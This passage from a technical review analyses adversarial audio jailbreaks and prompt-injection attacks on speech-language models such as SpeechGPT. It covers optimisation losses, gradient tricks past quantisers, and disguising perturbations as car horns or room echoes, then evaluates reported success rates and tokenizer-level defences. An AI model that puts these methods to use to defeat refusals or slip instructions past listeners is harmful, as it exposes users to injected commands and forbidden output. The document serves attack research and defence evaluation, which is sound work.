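The corrected loss also suggests why a triplet loss could outperform a mean-square loss. Suppose the attacker wants unit 2 for frame 3, which is at (2.7, 1.2) in the toy codebook. The squared distances are 1.73 to the intended centroid and 2.93 to the nearest wrong one, so the triplet loss is 1.73 − 2.93 + 1 = −0.2, which is clipped to 0. The optimisation can then focus on other frames. A mean-square loss would still be 1.73 and would keep pulling the vector towards the centroid. This pull is unnecessary, and the vector may be unable to reach the centroid, because a centroid is an average over many frames and perhaps no sound in that context produces exactly that vector.

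The margin is stricter when the centroids are closer together. If the intended centroid and a wrong one are a distance D apart, the vector must be at least α/(2D) past the border between them. For the toy centroids (1, 1) and (4, 1), D is 3, so the vector must be at least a sixth of a unit past the border. For the centroids at 0 and 1 in the table, it must be at least half a unit past, which is all the way to the centroid. A margin gives some protection against small later changes to the audio, such as rounding when the attacker saves the file.

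With the corrected loss, a frame in the wrong cell always contributes at least 1. If the stopping threshold of 0.1 applies to the sum over frames, the optimisation can stop early only when every frame has its intended unit. If it applies to the average over 200 frames, the optimisation could stop with as many as 19 frames still in the wrong cell.

The formula specifies one intended unit for each frame, but SpeechGPT merges repeats, so an attacker can also choose how long each unit lasts. With one frame per unit, a 200-unit suffix lasts four seconds and the sound must move to a new cell every 20 milliseconds. With three frames per unit, the suffix lasts 12 seconds, but the sound has more time to change between cells. Kang and colleagues don't discuss this choice.

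### Making the suffix sound like a car horn

Kang and colleagues report that AdvWave's optimised audio is often "screechy" when nothing constrains how it sounds, so listeners would notice it and a noise filter might remove it. They don't expect limiting the size of the perturbation to solve the problem, because even a small change to speech can alter its syllables. They therefore leave the request unmodified and try to make the suffix resemble an everyday sound, such as a car horn, a dog's bark or the hum of an air conditioner.

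The second phase minimises L_align + λ L_stealth, where λ sets the balance between matching the units and sounding natural. To compute L_stealth, Kang and colleagues give Qwen2-Audio the audio and ask whether it is simply the chosen noise. The loss is the cross-entropy between the model's answer and the desired one. Because Qwen2-Audio takes continuous features, this loss is differentiable with respect to the waveform.

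Kang and colleagues found that adding this guidance improved their stealthiness score and left the attack success rate about the same for all three kinds of noise. But they tested this only on Qwen2-Audio, where the attack has no units to match. On SpeechGPT, the two terms are more likely to conflict. A steady horn would probably tokenize into long runs of a few units, which merging would shorten to a handful. A suffix that must produce 200 chosen units has to vary far more over time than a horn does.

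There is some room for compromise, since many waveforms can share the same units and the attacker needs only one that sounds acceptable. Measuring how much room there is at SpeechGPT's error rates would require running the same comparison on SpeechGPT and reporting the unit match rate for several values of λ.

The classifier can also be fooled, because an optimiser with Qwen2-Audio's gradients may find a sound that the model labels as a car horn but a person wouldn't. Kang and colleagues partly address this by including human ratings in the stealthiness score. When the attack targets Qwen2-Audio, the same model also classifies the noise, which is a further complication.

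### Replacing the quantiser with an approximation

In a two-stage attack, the second stage treats every unit as equally important. If a waveform recovers 190 of 200 units, the alignment loss doesn't measure whether the ten missing ones were essential. A one-stage attack keeps the language model's loss throughout, so it can replace a unit that is hard to produce with another that works as well. This requires a way to get a gradient past the quantiser.

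Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) developed such an attack for images in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*. They attacked Chameleon, a Meta model that converts each image into 1,024 tokens and processes them together with text tokens, much as SpeechGPT does with speech units. They trained a small two-layer network, called a tokenizer shortcut, to approximate the step from encoder vectors to the language model's input. Unlike the quantiser, this network is continuous, so the attacker can compute a gradient from the target response to the pixels.

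Rando and colleagues built two versions of the shortcut. The embedding shortcut converts each encoder vector directly into an embedding for the language model. The 1-hot shortcut converts each vector into weights over the vocabulary, and the model receives the weighted average of the embeddings. For each of 80 harmful requests, they optimised an image for up to 500 steps, with no limit on how distorted it could look. They tested the images with the shortcut in place and again with Chameleon's real tokenizer.

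| Attack, optimised separately for each request | Success with shortcut | Success with real tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Image, embedding shortcut | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Image, 1-hot shortcut | 71.3% | 47.5% |
| Text tokens found with GCG | not applicable | 63.8% |

The right-hand column shows what an attacker could do to a deployed model. The embedding shortcut can output vectors that don't correspond to any token. The attack evidently depends on these vectors, because it fails completely once the real tokenizer replaces each vector with a token. The 1-hot shortcut works better because its output is always a mixture of real embeddings, and often close to a single one.

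Rando and colleagues optimised a single image on ten requests using the embedding shortcut, then tested it on 80 others. The model complied with 72.5% of them, compared with 2.5% without any attack. Images from the embedding shortcut never worked with the real tokenizer in the per-request test, so the 72.5% almost certainly applies to the model with the shortcut in place, and only someone running the model could set up that shortcut.

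Rando and colleagues also conclude that image attacks outperform text attacks and take about a third of the computation. They take less because each gradient step updates all 1,024 image tokens, while GCG runs the model on 512 candidates to change one text token. With the real tokenizer, however, GCG succeeds more often, at 63.8% compared with 47.5% for the best images.

The 1-hot shortcut was sensitive to its temperature, which controls how evenly it spreads its weights. At a temperature of 1, nearly all the weight fell on one token, so the gradient almost vanished and no image worked with the real tokenizer. Success rose to 47.5% at a temperature of 6 but fell to zero at 10, presumably because the mixtures no longer resembled any real token.

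In the experiment, restating the request in the target response also raised the success rates of both shortcuts. With "Sure" alone as the target, they succeeded 18.8% and 13.8% of the time, compared with 70.0% and 71.3% when the target also named the task.

### One-stage attacks on audio

The simplest way to pass gradients through a quantiser is the straight-through estimator. The forward pass quantises as usual, and the backward pass treats the quantiser as if it had returned its input unchanged. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) tests an attack that uses this method on a speech recogniser that receives audio only after a neural codec has encoded and decoded it. It also tests an attack that uses a soft version of residual quantisation, in which each stage subtracts a weighted mixture of codebook entries, rather than a single entry, from the remainder.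 Both attacks are designed only to make the transcript wrong, so neither has to produce particular tokens.

Even with a straight-through gradient, it matters where the attacker measures the loss. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) compares losses computed from vectors before and after quantisation. The gradients are the same, but the loss values differ, and the attack uses those values to decide which perturbation to keep. Measuring before quantisation was the most effective choice in nearly all cases. Zhang and colleagues also compute T-SemAttack's loss before quantisation. These attacks push features away from their original values, while AdvWave pulls them towards chosen centroids. The advantage should be similar for AdvWave, because a loss computed before quantisation changes as features move towards a border, even before any unit changes.

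The straight-through estimator can't be applied directly to a unit-based speech-language model. In a codec, the quantiser replaces a vector with a centroid of the same length, so the gradient can pass back unchanged. In SpeechGPT, the unit selects an embedding from the language model's matrix, and this embedding has a different number of dimensions from the encoder's vectors. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) solve this problem with Gumbel-Softmax in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. Their attack, AudioHijack, is the closest audio counterpart to the tokenizer shortcut.

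AudioHijack converts the distances between a vector and the centroids into weights. Leaving out the random noise that the method adds, the weight of unit k is

p_k = exp(−||x − c_k|| / τ) / Σ_i exp(−||x − c_i|| / τ)

where τ is the temperature. For frame 2 in the toy codebook, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12 for units 1, 2 and 3. In the forward pass, the language model receives the embedding of a single unit. In the backward pass, the attack pretends that the model received the average of all the embeddings, weighted by p_k. If unit 2 would help the target response, the gradient moves the vector towards c₂, which raises the weight of unit 2, and eventually the vector crosses the border.

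Chen and colleagues used a temperature of 10, which makes the toy weights 0.35, 0.34 and 0.31. These weights are nearly equal, so distant units affect the gradient as well as the nearest ones. Their printed formula takes the logarithm of a negative distance, which is undefined. The logarithm is probably a mistake, because they describe these distances as logits, the usual inputs to such a formula. Readers can check this in their released code.

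Unlike the embedding shortcut, this design uses real units in the forward pass, so the loss is computed on an input that the model could receive. The random noise may sometimes select a unit other than the nearest, however. AudioHijack also doesn't need to train a separate network, because the codebook already provides the distances.

The attack is meant for prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that someone else gives the model. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a meeting recording that an attacker has altered. The attacker has the model's weights but doesn't know what the user will ask, so Chen and colleagues optimised each 15-second clip on 100 user instructions and tested it on 100 others. They ran 3,000 optimisation steps for unit-based models and 2,000 for the rest.

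AudioHijack hides its change to the recording by making it sound like an echo. It divides the recording into pieces of about 0.2 seconds and convolves each one with a short learned filter, which starts as the measured echo of a real room. A penalty keeps the result close to how the recording would sound in that room. A listener may wonder about AdvWave's suffix because it is an extra sound, whereas an echo only changes a sound the listener already expects. However, an echo gives the attacker less freedom to move features than an arbitrary suffix does.

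Chen and colleagues tested 13 models, three of which take speech units. Apart from SpeechGPT, the models produced the exact target text more than 91% of the time on average. These included the unit-based models GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio, so a quantiser doesn't prevent a one-stage attack. On SpeechGPT, the rate was 23% to 57%, depending on the type of misbehaviour.

They attribute the gap to SpeechGPT's vocabulary of 1,000 units, which they say constrains the search. GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio each have more than 16,300. But the number of possible sequences can't be the reason. At 50 units per second, a 15-second clip allows about 10²²⁵⁰ sequences on SpeechGPT before merging. GLM-4-Voice uses only one unit per 80 milliseconds, which allows about 10⁷⁹⁰.

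Cell size is a more plausible explanation. With only 1,000 centroids, the cells are probably larger, so a subtle echo moves fewer vectors across a border. Chen and colleagues similarly mention "finer-grained perturbation optimization" with larger vocabularies. SpeechGPT's poor understanding of speech and differences between the encoders could also contribute. Retraining the k-means codebook with several values of K would test the explanation, but the language model would have to learn each new set of units first.

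## How well the attacks work and what the measurements leave out

Two published attacks search for units and then fit a waveform to them. On SpeechGPT, Ma and colleagues report a success rate of 89%, while Kang and colleagues report 60% for AdvWave. Both figures are well above the rate for the same requests read aloud. But the studies used different requests, judges and definitions of success, so the gap doesn't show which attack is stronger.

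### The two tests

Ma and colleagues drew ten questions at random from each of six categories in ForbiddenQuestionSet, an existing collection of questions that usage policies prohibit. They kept the set small because people judged most of the replies. Two of their baselines, Voice Jailbreak and Plot, come from earlier work on GPT-4o and place the question in a spoken fictional scenario.

| Category | Request read aloud | Plot | Voice Jailbreak | Optimised units, no request | Request plus optimised units |
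|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 20% | 10% | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| Hate speech | 30% | 70% | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Physical harm | 40% | 40% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Fraud | 20% | 20% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Pornography | 30% | 40% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Privacy violation | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Average | 23% | 30% | 75% | 83% | 89% |

The Voice Jailbreak column matters most for judging the practical threat. An attacker who tells SpeechGPT a story, with no access to its internals, succeeds 75% of the time. Access to the tokenizer, the vocoder and thousands of loss values raises the success rate by 14 percentage points, or eight or nine questions out of 60.

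Kang and colleagues took 520 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful instructions, and converted them to speech with OpenAI's synthesiser. They compared AdvWave with three attacks that optimise text against a related text model and then convert the result to speech with the same synthesiser. GCG appends an unreadable suffix, BEAST appends a more fluent one, and AutoDAN wraps the request in a long, readable prompt. The table gives success rates as judged by a language model.

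| Audio | SpeechGPT | Qwen2-Audio | LLaMA-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified request | 5.3% | 1.5% | 52.3% |
| GCG text read aloud | 17.0% | 6.9% | 54.6% |
| BEAST text read aloud | 6.0% | 10.4% | 52.3% |
| AutoDAN text read aloud | 0.1% | 72.3% | 24.2% |
| AdvWave | 60.3% | 88.4% | 75.1% |

Only the SpeechGPT column involves speech units. AdvWave's final success rate is lowest there, although its gain over the unmodified request is 55 points, compared with 23 on LLaMA-Omni. Kang and colleagues attribute SpeechGPT's resistance to extensive instruction tuning on user conversations. Another possible reason, which the experiment can't distinguish from the first, is that of the three models, only SpeechGPT requires the attacker to also find a sound that produces the chosen units.

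### What counts as a success

Kang and colleagues scored every reply in two ways. A word check counts the attack as a success if the reply contains no phrase from a list of refusals such as "I'm sorry". A language model fine-tuned as a judge checks whether the reply is harmful and answers the request.

On SpeechGPT, the two methods give similar success rates for AdvWave, 64.3% and 60.3%. But on LLaMA-Omni, the word check counts 92.8% of the unmodified requests as successes and the judge only 52.3%, so about 40% of the replies avoided the listed phrases without giving a harmful answer. The word check can also miss successes. For AutoDAN on Qwen2-Audio, it gives 64.8% and the judge gives 72.3%, so at least 7.5% of the replies contained a refusal phrase and still gave a harmful answer.

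The word check found a refusal phrase in 93.5% of SpeechGPT's replies to unmodified AdvBench requests. Some of these replies may not be refusals, since "I'm sorry, I didn't understand" would also match. Still, a figure this high suggests that the model declines blunt requests fairly often, which is useful evidence because refusals are hard to find in its developers' own examples.

In JALMBench, which includes a re-run of AdvWave, Peng and colleagues counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o, acting as judge, scored the reply 4 or 5. A 4 means the reply contains clearly prohibited content but doesn't fully do what the user asked. To check the judge's consistency, they had it score 1,080 replies three times with random sampling, and the verdict changed for only 0.83%. Agreement among GPT-4o and two other language models was also high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.913, where 1 is perfect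 agreement.

Ma and colleagues describe no comparable checks, and they don't report their scoring rules, the number of judges or how often the judges agreed with each other. In the one reply they print, the model agrees to a violent request and then lists steps too generic to help anyone. That reply would count as a success if judges scored only whether the model agreed, but it might not if they scored whether it gave real help.

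### Why the two headline rates are not comparable

SpeechGPT complied with 23% of even the unmodified requests in one study and 5.3% in the other. The questions in ForbiddenQuestionSet may be more likely to get answers than AdvBench's instructions, or the human judges may have been more lenient than the language-model judge. Either difference would also raise the measured compliance rate under attack.

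Calculating the share of initial failures that each attack turned into successes roughly corrects for their different starting points. For Ma and colleagues, this share is (89 − 23) / (100 − 23), or about 86%. For AdvWave, it is (60.3 − 5.3) / (100 − 5.3), or about 58%. The gap remains, but the correction doesn't account for differences in how hard the remaining requests were or how strict the judges were.

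The attacks also worked under different constraints. AdvWave left the recording of the request unchanged and had to make its suffix resemble a car horn. Ma and colleagues could add noise to the entire clip, and they don't say which noise budget produced the 89%. Their search also stops when the loss and the model's reply indicate a jailbreak, so replies are checked during the search as well as in the final scoring.

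The number of replies per question could also affect the reported success rate. Ma and colleagues mention "repeated inference" on the finished audio, but not how many times they ran the model or how they combined the results. If a clip produces a forbidden reply half the time, the expected success rate is 75% when one success in two attempts is enough, but 50% when the attempts are averaged.

### Success when nobody asks for anything

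The 83% in the table comes from clips with no spoken request, so a "success" there must mean something other than agreeing to a harmful request. Ma and colleagues call this baseline "Random Noise", which is misleading because their search chose every unit in the clips.

The attack probably works as in this harmless example. Suppose the target response begins "Here is a recipe for lentil soup". The attacker searches for units that make this opening likely, and the resulting clip sounds like noise. If the model writes the opening, it will probably continue with a recipe, because one usually follows such a sentence. Nobody requested a recipe, so the topic came from the target response, and the units only had to trigger the opening.

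The judge must then compare the reply with the attacker's intended question, because the audio contains no question. This reasonably tests whether sound can make a model produce forbidden content chosen by the attacker. It does not show that the model recognised a harmful request in the noise, or that it processed a request and failed to refuse it.

Ma and colleagues conclude that linguistic content makes the attack more effective, because adding the spoken request raised the average success rate from 83% to 89%, a difference of three or four questions out of 60. For 50 successes in 60 independent trials, the 95% confidence interval is about 72% to 91%, so the data are compatible with no benefit. With the request, the success rate was lower in fraud, at 80% against 90%, and the same in pornography.

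The data support the more limited conclusion that meaning alone has little effect and optimised units alone have a large one. A useful further test would be to attach a finished suffix to a harmless question. If the model still produced the forbidden answer, the spoken request would be largely irrelevant. If it answered the harmless question, the suffix would be working more by turning off refusals. The published success rates aren't enough to distinguish these two weaknesses.

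### Figures that don't fit together

The results that Ma and colleagues report contain several inconsistencies:

- The text gives an average of 30% for harmful requests read aloud, but the values in the table average 23%. Plot averages exactly 30%, so the figure in the text probably comes from the wrong row.
- The text says that the full attack has the highest success rate in every category. It trails in fraud and only ties in pornography.
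- Ten questions with one trial each cannot give 95%, the reported rate for illegal activity. That takes at least 20 trials, such as two per question, which would fit the mention of repeated inference.
- In a separate test of voices, the results for one voice match the main results in five categories. In fraud, they are 90% instead of 80%. If both tables describe the same run, one of the two values is wrong.

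AdvWave's figures have a smaller problem of the same kind, because no whole number of successes out of 520 requests gives 17.0% or 64.3%. Kang and colleagues may have averaged several runs or left out some requests, but they don't mention either.

These inconsistencies don't undermine the main finding that optimised audio works much better than plain speech. In the study by Ma and colleagues, plain speech succeeded 14 times and optimised audio about 53 times out of 60, a gap far too large for a copying error or a few extra trials to explain. The inconsistencies matter more for the small differences, such as the six points between clips with and without a request.

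### What the voice test varied

Ma and colleagues repeated the attack with three of OpenAI's synthetic voices and concluded that it is robust to changes in speaker identity. The attack averaged 90.8% with Fable, which they describe as neutral, and 88.3% with both Nova, a female voice, and Onyx, a male voice.

The test shows only that the search can find a suffix for each of three versions of a request. Changing the voice that reads the request changes only the units at the start of the sequence, and the final clip has the vocoder's voice in every case.

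It doesn't show that a suffix found for one voice works when added to speech in another, which an attacker would need to add a prepared sound to somebody else's speech. Voice seems to have little effect on SpeechGPT's compliance when there is no attack. The model complied with between 19.5% and 27.2% of plain requests across the accents, synthesisers and human speakers that Peng and colleagues tried in English.

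### How the audio sounds

Sound quality matters because a listener may stop a suspicious recording. Ma and colleagues measured it with NISQA, a neural network that predicts how listeners would rate speech quality. Clips with a spoken request scored higher than clips without one in all six categories. The paper shows these scores only in a chart.

The clips with a request scored higher on NISQA, as expected from a measure of speech quality, because the other clips contain no speech. NISQA doesn't test whether a listener would notice the suffix or find it odd. Ma and colleagues suggest that better audio quality may make the attack more effective, since the attack also succeeded more often with the clips that had a request. But adding the request could raise both scores independently, and a comparison of only two kinds of clip can't rule that out.

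AdvWave's stealthiness score is a mean of three parts, each between 0 and 1:

S = (S_NSR + S_Mel + S_Human) / 3

S_NSR is 1 − NSR/20, where NSR is the noise-to-signal ratio. S_Mel is (cosine similarity + 1)/2, where the similarity is between the spectrograms of the original and altered audio. For S_Human, two people listened to both clips and rated from 0 to 1 how likely it was that the only change was added natural background noise.

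On a scale where an unmodified request scores 1, Kang and colleagues report 0.72 for AdvWave on SpeechGPT, compared with 0.45 for GCG text read aloud and 0.29 for AutoDAN. They say the metrics and human ratings confirm that the audio is indistinguishable from natural sounds.

An average of 0.72 isn't enough to confirm that. S_Human could be anywhere from 0.17, if S_NSR and S_Mel were both perfect, to 1, if the other two averaged 0.58. The paper doesn't list the three parts separately, so readers can't tell how natural the raters found the sound. Also, if the spectrogram values are never negative, the cosine can't fall below 0, so any clip gets an S_Mel of at least 0.5, even if it sounds strange.

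The score also leaves out the harmful request, which remains audible before the suffix. A suffix that sounds like a real car horn could still help against a filter that detects unnatural noise, but Kang and colleagues don't report testing such a filter.

### Running AdvWave again

Peng and colleagues ran the white-box version of AdvWave on the same three models, without the stealthiness term. On SpeechGPT, the success rate rose from 20.7% for plain speech to 72.4%, which supports the original finding using different requests and a different judge. The attack succeeded on about 65% of the requests that had failed as plain speech, somewhat more than the 58% in the original study.

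Peng and colleagues left out the stealthiness term because, they say, the attack succeeds more often without it. Kang and colleagues had found that the term made little difference, though only on Qwen2-Audio. On that model, the attack succeeded 82.9% of the time in Peng and colleagues' re-run, compared with 88.4% in the original, even though it had one constraint fewer. The requests and judges in the two studies differ too much for such a small gap to show whether the term affects success.

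The benchmark is more useful for comparing AdvWave with other attacks, because the requests and the judge stay the same.

| Input to SpeechGPT | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain spoken request | 20.7% |
| 18 simple edits of the recording, such as changes of pitch or speed | 69.5% |
| White-box AdvWave | 72.4% |
| 600 random combinations of edits | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o rewords the request for up to 30 rounds | 83.3% |
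| 40 persuasive rewordings of the request | 93.1% |

White-box AdvWave needs the model's weights, yet it scores only about three points higher than a set of simple edits that anyone could make. Several of the other attacks get many attempts per request and need only one to succeed, so their success rates in the table are higher than a single edited clip would achieve, though an attacker can usually try again. In this test, rewording the request worked better than searching for units.

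The attack in which GPT-4o rewords the request is also called AdvWave. It comes from the December 2024 preprint by Kang and colleagues and searches for words rather than units. The highest success rates published under the name AdvWave are for this version, including the benchmark's 96.2% average across 12 models. *Now You Hear Me* (2026), a study of narrative framing and vocal delivery, reports 87% for AdvWave on OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime. That must also be the rewording version or something like it, because the white-box attack requires gradients, which OpenAI doesn't give users.

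### Where the attack fails

AdvWave fails on about 40% of requests to SpeechGPT, and the results don't show why. The search may not find units that work, or the waveform may not produce the units the search found. For example, the overall success rate would be about 60% if the units worked 95% of the time when the attacker inserted them directly and 63% of those attacks survived the conversion to sound. It would also be about 60% if the units worked 65% of the time and 92% survived. The attacker would need a better waveform in the first case and a better search in the second.

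Neither study of SpeechGPT reports a unit match rate, which would help to distinguish these cases, or the success rate for the same sequences before and after conversion. The match rate would also show whether the attack works for the reason its designers give. If a clip succeeds with only half its intended units, the model may be responding to the disturbance in general, much as it responds to a change of pitch or speed.

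Neither study reports the computing time per request. Peng and colleagues found that attacks with success rates above 60% typically took at least 100 seconds per request, but they timed the rewording version of AdvWave, not the white-box one.

### Playing the sound in a room

Both studies gave SpeechGPT digital audio directly. If the attacker plays the sound through a loudspeaker, the room adds echoes and background noise, the microphone changes the balance of frequencies, and the recording may start at a different point within a frame. Any of these can alter units, and the attacker can't correct them afterwards.

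Ma and colleagues leave playback in real environments to future work. According to the survey by Feng and colleagues, Sadasivan and colleagues made their attack more robust to physical playback by applying varied distortions to the audio during optimisation. The model they attacked takes continuous features. The same approach could work against models that take discrete units, but each distorted copy would have to produce the right units, which would probably require more noise or a less precise target.

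### Transfer to other models

In their preprint, Kang and colleagues tested transfer directly by optimising audio on SpeechGPT and submitting it to GPT-4o's speech interface, where it rarely succeeded. The preprint gives the exact rates only in a chart, and the conference version omits the test. The result contradicts the survey by Feng and colleagues, which credits AdvWave with improving the transferability of adversarial audio.

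Poor transfer is unsurprising because unit 549 is a region in the feature space of SpeechGPT's encoder. A different encoder divides sound differently, so audio adjusted to fall inside that region has no particular significance for it. Attacks that rely on spoken words avoid this problem. In another experiment in the preprint, with a different set of harmful requests, AutoDAN prompts read aloud succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-4o's speech interface, compared with 8% for the plain requests.

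The test is less informative about language models that share a tokenizer, because the same audio should produce the same sequence of units for each model, and only the effect of that sequence could differ. An attacker might then develop a suffix on a public model and use it on a private one. Neither study of SpeechGPT tests this.

Ma and colleagues list "transferability across tasks" among the strengths of their attack. Their results show that the method works in six categories, but they optimised a new suffix for each question and report no test of a suffix on a question it wasn't made for. They also leave transfer between models to future work.

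### Newer unit-based models

Results from attacks on SpeechGPT, which dates from 2023, may not carry over to models that understand speech better and refuse more reliably. Peng and colleagues also tested two other unit-based models, Spirit LM and GLM-4-Voice, but only with attacks that need no access to the model's internals. Feng and colleagues attacked ten open models under black-box access, which rules out a search that depends on loss values. They also conclude that existing studies differ too much in set-up to be compared directly.

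The one-stage attack AudioHijack worked on GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio as prompt injection, not as a way to overcome refusals. A model may not have learned to resist saying a harmless phrase, so a high success rate on such phrases doesn't predict the rate on requests it has learned to refuse.

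## Defences at the tokenizer and in the language model

Developers can try to stop adversarial audio in a cleaning step before the tokenizer, in the tokenizer itself, in the language model, or in a filter that checks the units, the transcript or the reply. Most tests of these defences used ordinary noise or attacks on continuous-feature models, so the evidence on unit-based models is largely indirect.

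The results also depend on whether the attacker adapted to the defence. Replaying recordings made against an unprotected system only tests whether the defence stops those recordings. A much harder test is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the defence and optimises against the protected system.

### Keeping units constant under noise

Noise that a listener hardly notices can change many of a recording's units. *StableToken* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. The quantiser decides only once per frame, so a tiny disturbance can give a vector near a border a different unit. The usual speech-recognition training doesn't correct this, because it penalises wrong words, not changed units.

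StableToken makes five decisions per frame and combines them.

1. An encoder based on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, produces one vector for every 40 milliseconds of sound.
2. Five small linear layers, called branches, each convert this vector into 13 numbers.
3. Each branch keeps only the signs of its numbers, which gives 13 bits.
4. For each of the 13 positions, the tokenizer takes the bit that most branches chose.
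5. The 13 winning bits form a binary number, which is the unit. There are 2¹³ = 8,192 possible units.

Voting on bits can recover the right unit even when most branches produce the wrong one. In an example from Song and colleagues, the correct unit is 3485, and noise makes three of the five branches produce a different unit.

| Branch | Unit | Bit 5 | Bit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3485 | 0 | 1 |
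| 2 | 3517 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3517 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3485 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 3357 | 0 | 0 |
| Result of the vote | 3485 | 0 | 1 |

A vote on whole units would have ended in a tie between 3485 and 3517.

During training, a random minority of the branches receives a noisy copy of each recording and the others receive the clean one. A consensus loss penalises the distance between each branch's 13 numbers, p_i, and their average over all the branches, p̄:

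L_consensus = (1/5) Σ_i ||p_i − p̄||²

Most of the branches have clean input, so the average stays close to the clean value and the noisy branches learn to match it.

Song and colleagues tokenized clean and noisy versions of the same recordings and computed the unit edit distance between them, as a percentage. Lower values mean more stable units.

| Tokenizer | Gaussian noise | Real noise of unseen types | Average of six noise types |
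|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT with 500 units | 26.4% | 19.2% | 20.2% |
| R-Spin, an earlier noise-robust tokenizer | 21.6% | 14.8% | 16.5% |
| GLM-4-Voice's tokenizer | 42.4% | 28.6% | 31.1% |
| S3Tokenizer, 25 units a second | 35.4% | 24.6% | 26.2% |
| Mimi, eight codebooks | 72.7% | 42.6% | 53.4% |
| StableToken | 12.9% | 11.0% | 10.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from the training, not the vote. Under Gaussian noise, a version with a single branch had an edit distance of 34.5%. Using several branches lowered it to 30.8%, adding noisy copies in training lowered it to 24.8%, and the consensus loss lowered it to 12.9%. The vote may help even less against an attacker, because voting works best when the branches make independent mistakes. All five branches receive the same encoder vector, and the consensus loss trains them to respond alike, so an attacker who changes that vector affects all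 five in the same way.

The added stability did not obviously worsen performance on clean speech. Speech resynthesised from StableToken's units had a word error rate of 3.8% on clean read English, compared with 5.8% for S3Tokenizer. Song and colleagues also trained the same 3-billion-parameter language model with several tokenizers, and all the versions recognised clean speech about equally well. When unfamiliar noise was as loud as the speech, the StableToken version had a word error rate of 20.3%, compared with 29.9% for the baseline. Replacing the tokenizer in an existing model takes a lot of training, though, because the language model has to learn a new set of units.

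A tokenizer can be stable under one kind of disturbance and not another. *DC-Spin* (2024) describes a tokenizer trained to be insensitive to differences between speakers. With 500 units, its edit distance under added noise was 22.0%, compared with 50.6% for k-means units. Under pitch shifts, the two were almost equal, at 35.1% and 36.5%. The noise tests differ between papers, since Song and colleagues measured only 26.4% for 500 HuBERT units. *Factorized Self-Supervised Speech Tokenization* (2026) uses Song and colleagues' noise settings and reports about half the edit distance of its baselines.

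Song and colleagues tested StableToken only against noise, not against an attacker. Random noise pushes a frame's vector in no particular direction, while an attacker looks for the direction in which the tokenizer is weakest.

### Scrambling units is easier than choosing them

T-SemAttack, by Zhang and colleagues, shows how large this difference can be. The attacker has S3Tokenizer, HuBERT, Whisper's encoder and a set of conventional spectral measurements. Over 500 steps, the attack adjusts a perturbation δ to minimise

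L_sem = Σ_k cos( f_k(x), f_k(x + δ) )

where f_k(x) is the output of encoder k for recording x, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. A further penalty keeps the noise below the level at which the speech would mask it. The result is still audible. Twenty listeners rated the sound quality of the attacked clips at 3.0 on average, on a scale from 0 to 5.

The attack causes a token error rate of 99.88% on S3Tokenizer, compared with 56.12% for Gaussian noise of equal energy. This is close to the 99.98% expected if each token were chosen at random from the 4,096 possible tokens. The disturbance grows relative to the clean signal as it passes through the tokenizer, from 15% in the waveform to 77% in the spectrogram and 152% in the encoder's output.

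This doesn't mean that an attacker could make S3Tokenizer produce a chosen sequence. In the toy codebook with centroids (1, 1), (4, 1) and (2, 4), the frame at (2.3, 1.2) receives unit 1. To change it to any other unit, the attacker only has to move the frame across the nearest border, which is 0.2 away. To change it to unit 3, the attacker has to move the frame almost five times as far, to the nearest point of that unit's cell at (2.5, 2.17).

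A scrambling attack can also push every encoder in a similar direction. Zhang and colleagues extracted the direction that the encoders' gradients had most in common. Using it alone raised a HuBERT recogniser's word error rate to 155%, compared with 192% for the full attack. (The rate can exceed 100% because a recogniser may insert words nobody said.) A targeted attacker can't rely on one shared direction, because each frame has its own target and the targets depend on one tokenizer's codebook.

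This also explains why T-SemAttack transfers so well. On one English dataset, it raised the average word error rate of nine speech recognisers from 2.5% to 61.3%, although the attacker had the encoders of only two. The attack would usually make a speech-language model misunderstand the question, but that doesn't give the attacker control over its reply.

### Training a tokenizer on attacked speech

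Zhang and colleagues also built a tokenizer, ROSETok, to resist their attack. It follows the general design of the codec DAC, with an encoder, nine codebooks and a decoder. They trained it in two stages.

1. The tokenizer received speech with added Gaussian noise and learned to reconstruct the clean recording. At the same time, its encoder learned to produce vectors similar to Whisper's vectors for the clean recording. This stage used about 96,700 hours of English and Chinese speech and produced ROSETok-Base.
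2. Zhang and colleagues attacked 2,000 recordings with T-SemAttack and continued training on them, again with the clean recordings as the goal. This produced ROSETok-AAF, short for "attack-aware fine-tuning".

They tested each tokenizer by giving its features to a small language model trained only on clean speech to identify the intent of spoken commands. Higher scores are better.

| Features | Clean speech | Gaussian noise | T-SemAttack |
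|---|---|---|---|
| DAC | 25.1 | 9.1 | 13.9 |
| XY-Tokenizer | 92.3 | 87.8 | 23.1 |
| StableToken, before quantisation | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| StableToken, after quantisation | 91.0 | 89.5 | 27.9 |
| ROSETok-Base | 93.0 | 92.9 | 62.4 |
| ROSETok-AAF | 92.7 | 89.3 | 77.9 |

StableToken's score barely drops under Gaussian noise but falls by most of its value under the attack, so a tokenizer's stability under noise is a poor guide to its resistance to attack. ROSETok-Base was not trained on T-SemAttack, so its score of 62.4 is more informative than the tuned version's 77.9. Zhang and colleagues tuned and tested that version with the same attack, so its score shows that the training carries over to new recordings, but not that it carries over to new attacks.

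The table may also understate StableToken's robustness, because T-SemAttack optimises against Whisper's encoder and StableToken's encoder was initialised from it. ROSETok was trained to imitate Whisper's output but has a different encoder.

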